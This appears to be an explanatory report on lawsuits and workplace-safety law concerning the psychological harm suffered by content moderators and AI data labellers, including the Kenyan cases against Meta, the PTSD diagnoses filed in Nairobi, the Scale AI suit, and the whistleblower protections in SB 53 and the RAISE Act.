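| A union against Telus and Meta, Spain | Redundancies as retaliation | Union asked a court to cancel them in September 2026 |
| Labellers against Scale AI, California | Psychological harm from violent and abusive prompts | Filed in January 2025 |

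Selena Scola, who moderated Facebook posts through a staffing firm, brought the Californian case in 2018. The $52 million settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, an average of about $4,600 each before legal fees. Each was to receive at least $1,000, with more for those with a diagnosis and up to $50,000 for those who could prove further injuries.

Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish that moderation caused anyone's illness. The changes to working conditions may matter more than the money. Facebook agreed to give moderators in the United States tools that mute videos and show them in black and white, as well as weekly sessions with licensed professionals. The Nairobi moderators are still fighting for comparable care.

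### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Motaung, a South African who moderated content at Sama, sued in May 2022. He wants moderators at outside firms to have the same benefits as Meta's employees, according to MyJoyOnline. Meta has spent much of the time since arguing that Kenyan courts can't hear the case, because it is not based in Kenya and did not employ him. Nothias writes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that a judge rejected the first argument in February 2023, partly because Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there.

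The second case began after Meta closed the Nairobi moderation hub in January 2023. More than 200 people lost their jobs, and many lost their right to work in Kenya. Moderators sued that March, alleging that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama.

In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they did the work on Facebook's own software. Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the moderators, suggests in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that this was the first ruling of its kind in the world. If other courts took the same view, an AI company could be responsible for contractors who label its data on its own platform. But Ongaya's orders were interim, and a full trial could lead to a different conclusion.

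The judge also ordered medical, psychiatric and psychological care for the moderators. Meta then agreed to mediation, which failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

Meta lost an appeal in September 2024, when judges decided that the moderators could pursue their claims in Kenya. They did not rule on the claims themselves. The labour court was due to rule on both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the ruling without setting a new date, according to Capital News' *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026). The moderators were considering an appeal to the Chief Justice to speed up the cases.

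The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Sama's liquidation makes it more urgent to settle who employed the moderators, because former workers may recover little from a company with many creditors.

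The newest suit is closer to AI work because its 30 claimants include people who labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses, some of it sexual or violent, to train AI, according to Muthoni. They want the court to cancel non-disclosure agreements that have no end date. Workers who can't describe their job even after leaving it will find it harder to get treatment, a reference or a lawyer.

Reports of how much money the claimants want are unreliable. Muthoni gives 3.6 billion shillings in total and 100 million each, but 30 people at 100 million each would make 3 billion. Odongo reports that almost 190 moderators want the 3.6 billion. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* (2024) reports that the 185 moderators want $1.6 billion, but Nothias connects that figure with a separate lawsuit by victims of hateful posts about Ethiopia.

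### The diagnoses filed in court

In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. He assessed 144 of the 185 people in the case and classed about 117 of them (81 per cent) as having severe PTSD. Odongo adds that symptoms lasted at least a year after people left the job and that at least 40 people were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills.

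An experienced psychiatrist's assessment is better evidence than a questionnaire score. Some of the moderators' symptoms are also hard to explain by anything except the material they saw. For example, four had developed an aversion to patterns of small holes after seeing decomposing bodies.

The 81 per cent figure still can't show how common PTSD is among moderators. It comes from people who had joined a lawsuit over their treatment, volunteered for the assessment, and could receive more money if they were ill. Even if none of the 41 people without an assessment had severe PTSD, the rate among the claimants would be 63 per cent. In the American study by Gauthier and colleagues, where nobody was suing, interviewers found current PTSD in one of 19 moderators.

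The Nairobi moderators may really have been much sicker, because they had less support and saw footage from wars in their own region. They had also lost their jobs, and many had lost their work permits. Kanyanya concluded that moderation was the main cause of their conditions, but a court will probably want to know how he separated its effects from those of unemployment and earlier trauma. Foxglove's claim that the job "traumatised 100 percent" of those tested is too strong a conclusion to draw from a group of claimants.

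### Moderators in Spain and labellers in the United States

The Barcelona court's January 2024 decision classed a moderator's mental illness as a workplace accident instead of an ordinary sickness. The case concerned sick pay and social security, not compensation. Under Spanish rules, a worker off sick after a workplace accident gets 75 per cent of reference pay from the day after the accident. With an ordinary illness, the worker usually gets nothing for the first three days, then 60 per cent until the twentieth. The classification also puts on record that the job caused the illness, which could help in a later claim.

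The moderator's employer, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm Telus, laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. The main unions accepted a redundancy package. A smaller union, FIST, wants a court to cancel the redundancies, which it claims were retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. The suit is mainly about job security, but workers who are laid off may also lose employer-paid therapy.

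The suit against Scale AI, a data-labelling company, is the most relevant to red-teamers because the workers wrote harmful prompts as well as reading harmful material. They alleged that the company misled them about the job and gave them too little psychological support, and they asked for a medical monitoring programme. Scale replied that it gave people advance notice of sensitive material and let them opt out.

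In other suits, labellers have accused Scale of wrongly treating them as independent contractors. This matters for mental health because employment status can determine whether someone has sick pay or insurance for an injury at work.

### The duty to control psychological hazards

In the United Kingdom, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect employees' health, including their mental health, as far as is reasonably practicable. Employers must also assess the risks of the work. They have a further duty towards people they don't employ but whose health their business may affect. This duty can help contractors' staff in Britain, but not those abroad, such as moderators in Nairobi.

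European Union law has required employers since 1989 to assess and prevent risks in every aspect of work. It ranks preventive measures in an order much like the hierarchy of controls, so an employer that offers counselling but never considers lowering the quota has skipped the first steps. No separate EU directive covers psychological hazards in general, so much depends on national rules and inspectors. A newer directive on platform work, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to assess the psychological risks of automated systems that monitor or manage their employees.

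American safety law is weaker on psychological harm. The general duty in the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers recognised hazards that cause or are likely to cause death or "serious physical harm", and no federal standard addresses exposure to disturbing content. Injured employees can claim workers' compensation, but many states restrict claims for purely mental injuries, and independent contractors are usually not covered.

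Outsourcing can help an American claimant. Employees who are eligible for workers' compensation generally can't sue their own employer for negligence, but they may be able to sue another company that contributed to the injury. Scola, for example, worked for a staffing firm and sued Facebook.

An employer that has acknowledged a risk in writing will find it hard to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. In *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), the High Court of Australia ruled for a lawyer who had developed PTSD while prosecuting sexual offences. Her office had a policy on vicarious trauma but had not done enough to protect her. The decision doesn't bind courts outside Australia, but an AI company that publishes a warning about psychological harm and then gives its testers only a helpline number is in a similar position.

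ISO 45003, a voluntary international standard from 2021, gives employers guidance on managing these hazards, including excessive workload, lack of control, isolation and insecure work. It recommends that employers consult workers, put controls in place and check whether they are effective. A company can seek certification for its wider safety system under a related standard, ISO 45001, but certification doesn't prove that its moderators are well.

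A manager could apply the guidance to a red team in an afternoon. She might list three hazards: six hours a week of sexually violent material, a release date fixed before testing begins, and being unable to discuss the work at home. For each one, she would record who is exposed, what the company will change, who is responsible and when she will check the result. The assessment is incomplete if counselling is the only change listed for all three.

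### What unions want

In May 2023, more than 150 people who worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed Africa's first union of content moderators, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. UNI Global Union, an international federation that includes moderators' unions, has since called for limits on exposure, realistic quotas, 24-hour counselling, living wages and the freedom to organise.

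Most of these demands concern how companies organise the work, which safety specialists would also address first. A moderator who complains about her quota may lose her job, but a union can raise the same complaint without naming her. It can also ask several contractors for the same terms at once, so that a contractor with decent conditions doesn't lose business to a cheaper one.

A union that bargains only with the contractor may find that the AI company that hired the contractor has already fixed the price and the targets. The union needs to bargain with the AI company too, which is one reason the "true employer" ruling in Kenya matters so much to moderators' unions.

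### Frontier AI laws and people who raise concerns

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are meant to protect the public from dangerous AI models. They regulate companies that develop the most advanced models, but neither requires a company to limit staff exposure to disturbing material, provide counselling or measure burnout.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who raise concerns. A developer can't punish an employee responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting a concern to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate it. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and give them monthly updates on the report.

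The monthly update could help someone whose earlier warnings went unanswered, but the protection covers only some people and some concerns. An evaluator who is employed by a frontier developer and finds that managers have hidden a biological weapons risk should qualify. A labeller at an outside firm who reports that her colleagues are having panic attacks would not, though other Californian laws protect employees who complain about unsafe working conditions.

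New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower section. Staff in the state can instead use its general whistleblower law, which also covers many independent contractors. The European Union's whistleblower rules also cover the staff of contractors and subcontractors, and have applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. In the United Kingdom, workers can be protected when they report a danger to anyone's health or safety, including a colleague's, if they reasonably believe the report is in the public interest.

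These laws mostly help after a company has retaliated, and a worker may then wait years for a judgment. Anyone thinking of reporting a danger should talk to an employment lawyer before sending any documents, because the law may protect a report to a regulator but not a post on social media.
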